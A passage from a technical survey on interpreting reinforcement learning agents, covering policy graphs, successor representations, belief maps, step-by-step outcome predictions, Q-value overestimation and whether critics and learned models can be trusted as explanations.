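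The later version of *Graying the black box* develops this method further. In Breakout, its clusters show that the agent first digs a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and then keeps the ball above them. Once it starts digging, the agent stays in the tunnel-digging clusters until the tunnel is complete. In Pac-Man, the graph shows the agent visiting the four bonus items in a fixed order.

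In a simple maze from the same work, the clusters depend on how states are described. An agent has to fetch a ball and bring it back, so it passes through the same places twice with different aims. Clustering by position alone merges the outward and return journeys. The researchers separated them by reflecting the coordinates of the return journey so that the two no longer overlapped.

The Atari emulator is deterministic and the agent nearly always takes its best action, so most of the uncertainty in these graphs comes from grouping states into clusters. A transition probability of 0.6 may only mean that the cluster contains two kinds of state, one somewhat more common than the other. *Graying the black box* acknowledges this and favours graphs whose transitions are nearly certain. It also removes transitions with a probability below 0.1, which simplifies the graph but would hide a 5 per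 cent chance of falling from a bridge.

### Matching values and matching behaviour

To check their graphs, Ben Zrihem and colleagues compute values from the graph and compare them with the network's average value in each cluster. If P contains the transition probabilities between clusters, r the average rewards and k the number of steps a transition takes, the graph's values are

V = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹ r

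where I is the identity matrix. This is the Bellman equation solved for V. (Both papers print a plus sign where the minus should be.) The two sets of values were similar, which they take as a clear indication that the graph fits.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems. For the merged node of B and D1, the graph's value is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.475 × 10 − 0.025 × 10 = 9, which is the value of both states. The transitions are wrong for each state, but the check finds no error because each state satisfies its own Bellman equation and the average of correct equations is also correct. If grouping by value works perfectly, the check can't detect the errors that grouping introduces into the transitions.

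*Graying the black box* also tests whether the graph can predict bad runs. The researchers made separate transition tables from the best and worst runs, then followed new runs through the graph and flagged each one once its transitions looked more like those of the worst runs. The unflagged runs scored higher than the average for all runs, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pac-Man. The paper calls this a performance gain, but nobody took over the flagged runs. The result still shows that the graph helps to predict bad runs, and it is a better test of the transitions than the comparison of values.

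Similar Q-values don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) train decision trees to imitate a network's Q-values. Each leaf contains a weighted sum of the features and can store transition probabilities to other leaves. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, a standard tree matched the Q-values more closely than theirs, with an average error of 0.18 against 0.47. But when the trees chose the actions, theirs scored −155 and the standard one −179, so theirs was closer to the network's −126.

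An error in Q changes the agent's action only if it changes which action has the highest value. A small error can do this where the action gap is small, while a large one may do no harm where the gap is large. Liu and colleagues also point out that the standard tree gave equal weight to the whole training record, including the agent's early mistakes, and tended to pick poor actions in key situations. Their best tree for Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, scored 148 against the network's 176 and had about 416 leaves, too many for a short explanation.

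### Does the next group depend only on the present one?

Anyone who reads several steps ahead in one of these graphs assumes that the next group depends only on the current one. Their forecast can be wrong even if every one-step probability is correct, because the way the agent reached a group can determine which of the group's states it is in, and therefore where it goes next.

For the assumption to hold exactly, all states in a group must have the same total probability of moving into each other group under the agent's policy. B and D1 fail this condition, since one never leads to D2 and the other always does. Sharing an action and a value isn't enough to meet it, and *Graying the black box* notes that grouped models in general need not satisfy the assumption.

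Topin and Veloso tested this assumption by using their graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. In PrereqWorld tasks without chance, the predictions were consistently correct. In two versions with chance, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps, without a sharp drop, and they conclude that the assumption is reasonable. The test is lenient, though, because it checks only actions. If a graph predicts the wrong place but the right action, the prediction still counts as correct.

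A stricter test is to count the transitions again with the previous step included. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at S and the graph merges B and D1. The robot then always goes from the merged node to D2 after "right" and never after "left". If the assumption held, the previous step would make no difference, so the node should be split. The test requires a record in its original order, such as the one TripleTree uses, and it divides the data into smaller counts. It can also miss earlier influences, such as the weather at the start of the trip.

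### Graph size and the CAPS study

Smaller groups make the assumption more accurate but the graph harder to read. In the methods so far, the analyst controls this balance through ε, the limit on leaves or the number of clusters. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) try to automate this choice in *CAPS*. Their method needs at most 500 recorded steps. It builds a tree of clusters from the states, actions and values, which can be cut at different heights to give larger or smaller graphs. It then picks the height with the lowest sum of three terms: the error in the clusters' values, the average uncertainty about the action within a cluster, and a penalty for each node.

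The value error compares a cluster's average value with an estimate from the clusters that follow it. The printed formula for this estimate leaves out the reward. For D2, the formula gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 instead of 10, so even a graph with one node per state would have a large error. Anyone reusing the method would need to add the reward term.

CAPS also labels the nodes in words. The user writes simple descriptions, such as "moving right slowly", and the method combines those that apply to enough of a node's states. A node that merges B and D1 could get the label "on the bridge or on the detour", which would at least alert the reader to the merge. McCalmon and colleagues don't discuss this benefit.

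In a test over about 2,000 steps per task, the CAPS graphs predicted the agents' actions about as well as the other graphs or better, except in one grid world where Topin and Veloso's method did better. McCalmon and colleagues then recruited 120 online workers and showed them pictures from Mountain Car. The workers had to find the matching node in a graph and predict the car's next action. Before the second question, they learned the correct answer to the first. These are the results for all responses:

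| Graph shown | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 3% | n/a |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Clusters from the network | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80 per cent for CAPS and 10 per cent for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses in each group. Over all responses, the figures are 70 and 16 per cent, which is still a large difference.

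It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from better groups. The CAPS graph had labels in words, the cluster graph had pictures and the Abstract Policy Graph had neither, so it's unsurprising that people couldn't match a picture to a node in the Abstract Policy Graph. A fair comparison of the groupings would give all three graphs the same kind of label. Without a graph, people scored 3 per cent, far below the third that random guessing among three actions would achieve, so intuition evidently misled them on these questions. This makes CAPS's 87 per cent more impressive, but the result comes from three chosen moments in one small task.

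A graph of what the agent does can't show what would have happened if it had acted differently. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends CAPS by forcing the agent to take a different action in a critical node and then letting it continue with its own policy. The paper reports the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. That probability comes from a separate neural network trained on about 100,000 samples, so readers can no longer check it against the graph. In a second user study, 68.2 per cent of participants became more confident that they understood the agent after asking three "what if" questions. Greater confidence is useful only if their understanding also improved, which this figure doesn't measure.

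## Recovering the future states behind a value

When the bridge holds 95 per cent of the time, B and D1 both have a value of 9, although a robot at B may fall into the river and a robot at D1 can't. The value doesn't show this difference because it is a single sum over everything that may follow. Several methods recover the separate terms of that sum, which show the states the agent can expect to visit.

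### A value as a weighted sum of visits

Write the transition probabilities under a policy, P_π, as a matrix with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The nth power of this matrix gives the probability of being in each state after n steps. The discounted visit count adds up these probabilities, with less weight on later steps:

M(s, s′) = Σₙ γⁿ P_πⁿ(s, s′)

The sum starts at n = 0, so the present state counts as one visit. The matrix M is the successor representation, which Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, credit to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. Computing it doesn't require infinitely many terms:

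M = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …

γP_π M = γP_π + γ²P_π² + … = M − I

(I − γP_π) M = I

M = (I − γP_π)⁻¹

Now let r(s) be the average reward on the step out of s under the policy. Each visit to s′ contributes r(s′), so

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) r(s′)

or V = Mr in matrix form. This is the formula that Ben Zrihem and colleagues used to check their graphs, but here the matrix itself is of interest. With the original bridge, r is 6 at B, 10 at D2 and 0 at S and D1. These are the counts for a robot that starts at S:

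| Policy | S | B | D1 | D2 | V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.45 × 6 + 0.405 × 10 = 6.75 |

The counts depend on the transition function and the policy, but not on the rewards. If the penalty for a fall were 50 instead of 10, r(B) would be −2, and the value of always going left would be 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. An analyst with M can work this out without simulating anything.

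For a fixed policy, a stored M is enough to work out the effect of a change in reward, but working out the effect of a closed path requires P. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that learned M by wandering through a maze at random. When it then found out that one location held a reward, it could compute the shortest route there without further practice. In another test, a barrier blocked the usual route, and the agent experienced the barrier only from the neighbouring state. The counts in M for states further back didn't change, so from the start the agent would still have headed for the barrier.

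Papers define the count in slightly different ways. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the present state and attaches each reward to the state where the agent arrives. This suits the bridge, because the goal and the river then have their own counts. For going left, the counts are 0.72 for the goal and 0.18 for the river, so the value is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4, which matches the split by type of reward. The paper's matrix formula, (I − γP_π)⁻¹ − I, has an extra factor of γ compared with its definition, which would lower the detour's value from 8.1 to 7.29. Dividing the result by γ corrects this.

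A discounted count combines how likely a visit is, how soon it comes and how often it happens. The 0.81 for D2 represents a visit that is certain to happen in two steps, but a 90 per cent chance of a visit on the next step would give the same number. Carvalho and colleagues note that M discards information about individual transitions. The complete matrix still determines P_π, which equals (I − M⁻¹)/γ, but the single row someone would look at to explain one state does not.

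### The shortest sufficient justification of an action

If a value is a sum, a few of its terms may be enough to justify an action. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest such set. (Juozapaitis and colleagues later used almost the same name for their smallest set of reasons.) The method needs the transition function, the rewards and the optimal policy. The designer may divide the reward into several variables, such as one for each degree requirement. The method then works as follows:

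1. For each value of each reward variable, compute the discounted number of times the agent will receive it after taking the best action.
2. Multiply each count by its reward. The resulting terms add up to the action's Q-value.
3. For each term, compute how much the total would fall if that reward were replaced by the lowest one possible for its variable.
4. Include the terms with the largest falls, one at a time, until the total exceeds the Q-value of every other action. Terms not yet included count at their lowest possible reward.
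5. Turn each included term into a sentence that gives the count and compares it with those of the other actions.

On the original bridge task, suppose one reward variable is 10 at the goal, another is −10 in the river, and both are 0 elsewhere. The detour reaches the goal 0.81 discounted times, which is worth 8.1. This alone doesn't explain the value, because the robot might also fall into the river on every step. The explanation must add that the robot avoids the river penalty 2.71 discounted times, which is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, with one term for each step of the trip. With both reward variables included, the total is 8.1, which exceeds the 5.4 for going left.

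Khan and colleagues tested the method on two larger tasks. The first was to recommend pairs of elective courses to students, using a transition model based on the grades of 14,000 undergraduates. The model had 117.4 million states, but grouping states by reward left at most four terms. They report explanations for 182 starting states, of which 134 needed one term and 48 needed two. The second task was to prompt people with dementia as they wash their hands. The explanations, meant for carers, needed between two and six of 19 possible terms. In general, explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

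The counts are hard to interpret because they are discounted. According to one handwashing explanation, doing nothing now will lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". With the task's discount factor of 0.95, its 100 steps have a total weight of only 19.9, and 12.71 is 64 per cent of that. A carer who knows only that the task lasts 100 steps might conclude that the system will stay silent about an eighth of the time. In the same explanation, the count for clean, dry hands is "about 0.71 times", which could mean a 71 per cent chance now or certain success about seven steps later. Khan and colleagues suggest thinking of the discount as a 5 per cent chance that the process stops at each step, which is mathematically correct but probably little help to a carer.

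They also showed each of 37 computer science students five course recommendations, three with computed explanations and two with explanations written by advisers. Students said that they understood the computed explanations without further information in 59 per cent of cases, and that these explanations helped them decide in 71 per cent. They initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations that had computed explanations, and changed their minds about nine after reading the explanation. When asked which they would trust most, 46 per cent chose both kinds together, 38 per cent the advisers' explanations alone and 16 per cent the computed ones alone. These answers show that students found the counts useful, but the study didn't test whether they understood the policy or chose better courses.

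Many of the students who wanted more information asked for the counts for other actions. Khan and colleagues therefore extended the system to show the same terms for the action the student preferred. The bridge robot's user needs the same comparison, which requires a separate set of counts for each action.

### Why Q-values alone don't reveal the future

Khan and colleagues start with the transition function, but many trained agents have only Q-values. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that it is impossible to recover the expected visits from Q-values. They state the result for tasks with more than one optimal policy and call the problem value ambiguity.

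Their example has no discounting and three states in which the agent chooses between two actions. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ and the other to s₂, both without a reward. In s₁ and s₂, one action gives a reward of 2, the other gives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Both actions at s₀ therefore have a value of 2. An observer who knows only that V(s₀) = 2 can't tell whether the agent will go through s₁ or s₂.

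The same thing happens on the bridge when its reliability is 0.95. The average reward at B is then 9, and the discounted visits after each action confirm that both are worth 8.1:

| First action | B | D1 | D2 | Goal | River | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

The counts differ in every column, but the Q-values are identical. No method that receives only the two 8.1s can reconstruct either row.

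The problem can arise without a tie, so it is wider than the theorem suggests. Replacing the original bridge with a place that always gives a reward of 6 would remove the risk of a fall, but the Q-values at S would still be 5.4 and 8.1, and going right would still be the only optimal choice. This is possible because a Q-value gives only one equation for many unknown visit counts.

Yau and colleagues' proof also covers only an observer who has nothing but values, which is narrower than their conclusion that no explanation of this kind is possible after training. Someone who also has P and the policy can compute M and fill in the table above. The observer needs the policy because the Q-values at S are tied. With P and Q but no rule for breaking the tie, the observer could work out what follows each action at S but not which action the robot will take.

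Even with P and the policy, we can't tell which experiences shaped a learned Q-value. If a Q-learning robot has crossed a bridge ten times and never fallen, no fall has affected its estimate for the bridge, even if falls are likely under the true P. To find out which experiences did affect the estimate, we need a record of the robot's training.

### Recording visits while the agent learns

Yau and colleagues have the agent fill in a second table, H, which they call a belief map. For each state-action pair, H(s, a) contains an entry for every pair that might come later. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s, a), the agent also updates

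H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α ( 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) )

Here 1₍ₛ,ₐ₎ is a map that is 1 at (s, a) and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward. It resembles the update used for reward decomposition, but has one part for each state-action pair instead of one for each type of reward. Yau and colleagues give matching rules for two other methods: Monte Carlo control, which learns from the returns of complete episodes, and double Q-learning, which uses two Q-tables to reduce overestimation.

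Suppose that H and Q both start at zero and that each state-action pair always gives the same reward, R(s, a). Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the Q-table then agree after every update, even in the middle of training:

Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′) = Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are 0. If the equation holds before an update, multiplying each entry of the new map by its reward and adding up the results gives

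(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( R(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a⁺) )

which is exactly the new Q-value.

The equation alone is a weak check on the map. S and D1 earn no reward on the bridge task, so the sum would equal Q whatever numbers were in their columns. But the proof shows more than the theorem states, because it holds for any R as long as a⁺ still comes from the original Q-table. If R is 1 for a single pair and 0 for all others, the sum reduces to one entry of the map, so that entry is the discounted visit count the agent would have learned for that pair by applying its updates to the same steps in the same order.

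Both conditions matter in practice. Two of the Frogger agents started with every Q-value at 5,000, so an empty map would have disagreed with their Q-tables from the beginning. The disagreement shrinks as updates replace the starting values, but it stays at 5,000 for an action the agent never tries. This remaining disagreement could be useful, since it would show that the action's high Q-value is left over from the start of training.

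The bridge violates the condition on rewards, because "forward" from B sometimes gives 10 and sometimes −10. Yau and colleagues deal with the same problem in blackjack by adding states such as "stuck and won" and "stuck and lost", so that the reward depends only on the state. On the bridge, this would delay the reward by one step and change its discounting. It is simpler to have the map count transitions instead of state-action pairs, which leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

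With a learning rate of 0.1, the map for B then has the following entries:

| Experience at B | Count for B to goal | Count for B to river | Q(B, forward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries at their correct values | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| The same, then one safe crossing | 0.82 | 0.18 | 6.4 |
| The same, then one fall instead | 0.72 | 0.28 | 4.4 |
| Ten safe crossings, starting from zero | 0.65 | 0 | 6.5 |

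After a fall, the robot acts on a value of 4.4. The belief map accounts for this value and the transition counts do not, because the latest fall has raised the river's weight in the map to 0.28.

The Q-value in the last row is close to the correct 6, even though no fall has contributed to it. The counts should add up to 1, since a robot at B is certain to make one crossing, but they add up to only 0.65 because the entries started at zero. After n crossings the sum is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so an analyst who knows the learning rate can work out that the robot has crossed ten times. The calculation is more complicated in tasks where the agent can return to the same state.

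The robot doesn't use the map to act, so overwriting an entry in H would leave its route unchanged, just as overwriting a visit counter would. Calling the map a belief therefore overstates its role, but the map does break down the exact number that the robot uses. The robot also doesn't have to store the map during training. An analyst with a complete, ordered log of the steps, the starting values, the learning rate and the tie-breaking rule could reconstruct it later by repeating every update. This is impossible if only the Q-table is kept.

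### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues' most useful experiment compares two blackjack agents, one well trained and one that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. In their example, the player's cards total 7, the dealer shows 5, and the player takes another card. For each agent, the researchers compared the belief map with a simulation of the policy, as in the method of van der Waa and colleagues. The poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going over 21, which explains why this agent stops taking cards too early. A simulation could show that the agent stops early, but it would not reflect the agent's misleading experience because it would draw cards from the real game.

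No single card can take a player from 7 to more than 21, so the losses in the belief map must come from later cards. The example shows that the method can expose a mistaken expectation, but it covers only one pair of agents in one position, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper also doesn't report how many recorded games the weaker agent had.

In cartpole, the pole-balancing task, the researchers divided the continuous positions and speeds into 162 states. The simulation is deterministic, so the same starting point always leads to the same path, but the belief map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the coarse states, each of which covers many real positions with different futures. The map also averages over what the agent learned under earlier policies, which may have widened the spread. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. The researchers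 confirmed that the map reproduced the Q-table in this task, apart from rounding errors.

In the taxi task, a driver collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, the belief map showed several possible routes overlapping, including the outward and return journeys. As the trip went on, the map narrowed to the shortest remaining path. Subtracting the second-best action's map from the best action's map gave contrastive explanations. In one position, the two maps showed different but equally good routes, a case of value ambiguity. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck.

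Yau and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks on cartpole and taxi, with a separate network to estimate the belief map. The consistency theorem no longer applies, because its proof needs H and Q to change in exactly the same way. Two networks with different layers don't, since each update also affects their outputs for other states. The researchers give the networks' random starting values as the reason, but starting both at zero wouldn't restore the guarantee. The taxi maps were fuzzier than those from the tables, although the routes were similar. They warn that a map from a network could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

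Size is another obstacle. For the Frogger task, a belief map would need 5,184 × 5,184 entries, or almost 27 million. It would be four times the size of the full transition table, and more of its entries would be nonzero because it covers everything that can happen later. Yau and colleagues suggest counting visits to concepts instead of states. In chess, the explanation for a move could then be that it will probably lead to a pinned knight. They didn't test this idea, and someone would have to choose the concepts and train the agent to recognise them.

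### One prediction for each future step

A discounted visit count still doesn't show when something will happen. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, keep the steps separate. The user chooses an outcome, such as a reward or an event. Let O_h(s, a) be its expected amount on step h, counting the action itself as step 1. For an event, this is the probability that it happens on that step. When the outcome is the reward,

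Q(s, a) = O₁(s, a) + γ O₂(s, a) + γ² O₃(s, a) + …

When the bridge holds 95 per cent of the time, both actions are worth 8.1, but their event probabilities differ. After going left, the robot reaches the goal on step 2 with probability 0.95 and falls into the river with probability 0.05. After going right, it reaches the goal on step 3 for certain. The values are 0.9 × (9.5 − 0.5) for left and 0.81 × 10 for right. From the probabilities, a user can see that going left gets the robot to the goal sooner but adds a small risk of falling into the river.

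With a known transition function, these probabilities follow from the step-by-step calculation described earlier. Ruggeri and colleagues learn them without one. Let Q_h be the discounted total of the outcome over the next h steps, with Q₀ = 0. After a step from s to s′ with outcome o, the update is

Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α ( o + γ Q_{h−1}(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a) )

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The difference between two neighbouring totals then gives the prediction for one step:

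O_h(s, a) = ( Q_h(s, a) − Q_{h−1}(s, a) ) / γ^(h−1)

Because a′ comes from the policy, the data can come from an agent that explores. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge to their correct values when stored in a table, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink suitably.

They justify learning totals by saying that the separate predictions can't be learned directly from exploratory data. This is true of methods that average complete recorded paths, but there is a direct rule that avoids the problem. After a step to s′, it moves O_h(s, a) towards O_{h−1}(s′, a′). This also removes the division by γ^(h−1), which magnifies errors in distant predictions. With γ = 0.9, it multiplies an error in the difference by about 21 at step 30. (Learning the totals with γ = 1 would avoid this too.)

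The experiment used a taxi with limited fuel. Each move uses one unit, including the one in ten that fail because of traffic. The agent loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel, and earns 10 for collecting the passenger and 20 for delivering them. The researchers first trained a nearly optimal policy with Q-learning, then trained separate predictors for events such as refuelling, pickup and running out of fuel.

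With 10 units of fuel in one position, the taxi was likely to collect the passenger on step 4 or 5 and deliver them on step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and collect the passenger on step 18 or later. The predictions showed a threshold in the policy between 9 and 10 units that a single value would not show. Even with 10 units, the taxi had some chance of refuelling, because early traffic could make it turn towards the petrol station.

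In another position, the policy moved south, which gave it a good chance of a quick delivery but a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel on step 6. This is close to the chance of at least one failed move in six, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47. Moving east would have required a longer trip with refuelling and carried a comparable risk overall. South was the better choice under the given rewards, but a designer who saw these probabilities might increase the penalty for running out of fuel. Ruggeri and colleagues propose using the method to make this kind of adjustment.

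They checked the predictions against exact probabilities for the states that the policy visited in 10,000 episodes. The root mean squared error was between 0.002 and 0.024 for every event. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, but the largest errors are much less reassuring. Depending on the event, these ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. The average errors are probably small partly because most events are very unlikely on most steps, so a prediction near zero is usually right. The answer to a question like "Why not east?" depends on the predictions for an action the policy rejected, where the largest errors occurred.

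Most errors were underestimates, because the totals start at zero and information about later steps has to pass through the totals for earlier ones. The chance that the trip had already ended was calculated as whatever probability was left over, so the underestimates made it too high. It appears in the charts as "terminated/unknown".

Unlike belief maps, these predictors are trained after the policy is complete, on their own data, so they estimate what the policy will lead to. If the robot avoids the bridge because its few crossings happened to go badly, well-trained predictors will show the bridge's true reliability but won't explain the error in the robot's Q-values. A belief map would show the falls that lowered those Q-values.

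Separate probabilities for each step also don't show which events occur in the same trip. A taxi might have a 30 per cent chance of refuelling on step 5 and a 70 per cent chance of delivering its passenger on step 10. These could be two alternative plans, one for trips with traffic and one for trips without, or some trips could include both events. To tell these cases apart, the user would need the probability that both events happen in one trip. The method can predict this only if someone defines the combination as an event and includes in the state whether the taxi has already refuelled.

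## Whether neural value networks and dynamics models can be trusted as explanations

Ruggeri and colleagues could check their taxi predictions because the task is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. For an agent that plays from screen images, nobody has the exact values or transition probabilities, so an analyst has to test the agent's networks against what happens. There are three separate things to find out:

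| Question | Test of a value network | Test of a learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Compare its values with the returns that follow | Compare predicted with actual next states, first one step ahead and then further |
| Does it cover the states in question? | Repeat this for states and actions the agent seldom meets | The same |
| Does the agent's behaviour depend on it? | Alter the values and see whether the actions change | Alter the predictions and see whether the actions change |

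A function can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, an engineer's log of crossings may be accurate but have no effect on the robot, and a Q-table may determine all of the robot's actions even if it is full of errors.

Checking the accuracy of value estimates takes a lot of data. At B, the robot's return is either 10 or −10, so a single crossing can't show that an estimate of 6 is wrong. The returns have a standard deviation of 8, so estimating their average to within 1 at the 95 per cent level takes about 250 crossings. If the agent rarely sees the same state twice, the analyst has to pool states with similar estimates and compare averages. A network can pass this test and still be useless for comparing states. For example, if it gives both B and D1 a value of 7.5 and the robot visits them equally often, the average return of (6 + 9)/2 = 7.5 matches the estimates even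 though D1 is better than B.

Testing whether an agent's actions depend on its Q-values requires a large enough change to those values. The robot's Q-value for the detour is 2.7 higher than Q(S, left), so raising Q(S, left) by 2 leaves its route unchanged, while raising it by 3 makes the robot go left. An analyst who tried only the smaller change might conclude that the robot ignores its Q-values. Adding 100 to both Q-values doesn't change the route either, because the robot uses only the difference between them. The overall level of an agent's values can therefore be badly wrong without affecting its actions.

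### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning tends to get this level wrong. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 8, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Highest | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
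| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Average:** 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 1 |

Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest one averages 8.5, which is 0.5 too high. With γ = 0.9, this makes the update target for the previous state 0.45 too high on average. The action gap averages 1 even though the choice makes no difference, so noise alone can cause a method like HIGHLIGHTS to rate a state as important.

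*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that estimation errors of any kind can cause Q-learning to overestimate action values, whether the errors come from chance events or from a network that fits the values poorly. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate for m equally good actions is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

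"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared the value estimates of deep Q-networks in six Atari games with the discounted returns that the trained agents collected. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games they were so extreme that the paper plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell when the overestimates began. An equal error in every value would have done no harm, but these errors differed between states and actions, so they changed what the agents did.

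Double Q-learning reduces the problem by picking the action with one set of values and evaluating it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's estimate of the chosen action in the table averages 8, the correct value. The Atari version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the same network as the second set, so the errors aren't fully independent. Its estimates came much closer to the actual returns, but *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial remedy. An agent's values therefore still need to be compared with its returns, even if it learned with a corrected algorithm.

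### Critics that fit their targets but not the returns

Actor-critic methods don't take a maximum over Q-values, but their critics can be inaccurate too. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the critics of two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, on simulated robots. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, the critics matched their training targets closely, even on data they hadn't trained on, but they were off from the true values by about 50 per cent.

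Both results are possible because the targets include the critic's own earlier estimates. In the simplest version, the target for a state is r + γV(s′). Suppose the robot's critic values D2 at 5 instead of 10. The target for D1 is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and a critic that outputs 4.5 fits it perfectly, although the correct value is 9. The error shows up only in the target for D2, where the reward arrives. PPO and TRPO usually mix several steps of real reward into the target, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that a critic's values are right.

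The agents learned well anyway because training can work even with a bad critic. The method subtracts the critic's estimate from the return to measure whether an action did better than expected. If the critic's estimate for S is 3, going right still gets the larger result, 8.1 − 3 = 5.1 against 5.4 − 3 = 2.4. In the basic form of the method, subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, and a better number makes the updates less noisy. Even the inaccurate critics helped a great deal, since agents without one earned almost ten times less reward.

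*Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) also reports that value networks struggle to fit the actual returns. Both studies used continuous-control tasks, so the 50 per cent figure can't be used as an estimate for critics in other kinds of systems. The results still show that an agent's success is weak evidence of its critic's accuracy.

### A critic and a policy that favour different things

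A critic can also assign high value to the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained actor-critic agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which only the coin earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward.

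Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This would have been hard to show with attribution on ordinary levels, because the coin and the wall always appear together there.

In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's value was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, so someone predicting its behavior from the critic would have expected it to stop there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The policy's behavior therefore matched neither the critic's values nor the designers' reward, which was for reaching the coin.

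The critic and the policy clearly don't match, but it's less certain that "the wall" and "moving right" correctly describe what they learned. Neither was trained on the far side of the wall, so the critic's lower values there are as much an extrapolation as the policy's movement. The safest conclusion is that the critic's values didn't predict the policy's behaviour in this unfamiliar situation.

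More varied training leads to a better policy. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the main result for the policy, and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. But a better policy doesn't guarantee a better critic, so the critic has to be tested separately.

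### What a deleted critic could have shown

The mismatch in CoinRun is possible because a trained policy network doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions. Deleting a separate critic therefore leaves every action probability unchanged. If the policy and critic share hidden layers, as in Hilton and colleagues' agent, deleting the final layer that outputs the value still doesn't affect the actions, but editing the shared layers can change both the actions and the value.

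A critic can still provide evidence about training, but the final version may lack the most interesting part of it. Suppose the robot starts by tossing a coin at S, and the critic correctly values S at 6.75. Going right is worth 8.1, which is 1.35 more than the critic's value for S, so training makes it more probable. By the end, the robot always goes right and the critic values S at 8.1, so the difference that produced the robot's preference is gone. To recover it, the analyst needs copies of the critic from earlier in training.

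An accurate critic can also help detect changes in the environment after deployment. If the agent's returns keep falling short of the critic's values, something in the environment has probably changed, whether or not the agent uses those values.

### Correct values from wrong predictions

An agent that plans with a learned dynamics model does use the model to choose its actions. This makes the model a promising source of explanations, but it may not predict real states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should be accurate only where this matters for planning. To make this precise, they use the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with any function v in place of V:

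T_π v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) )

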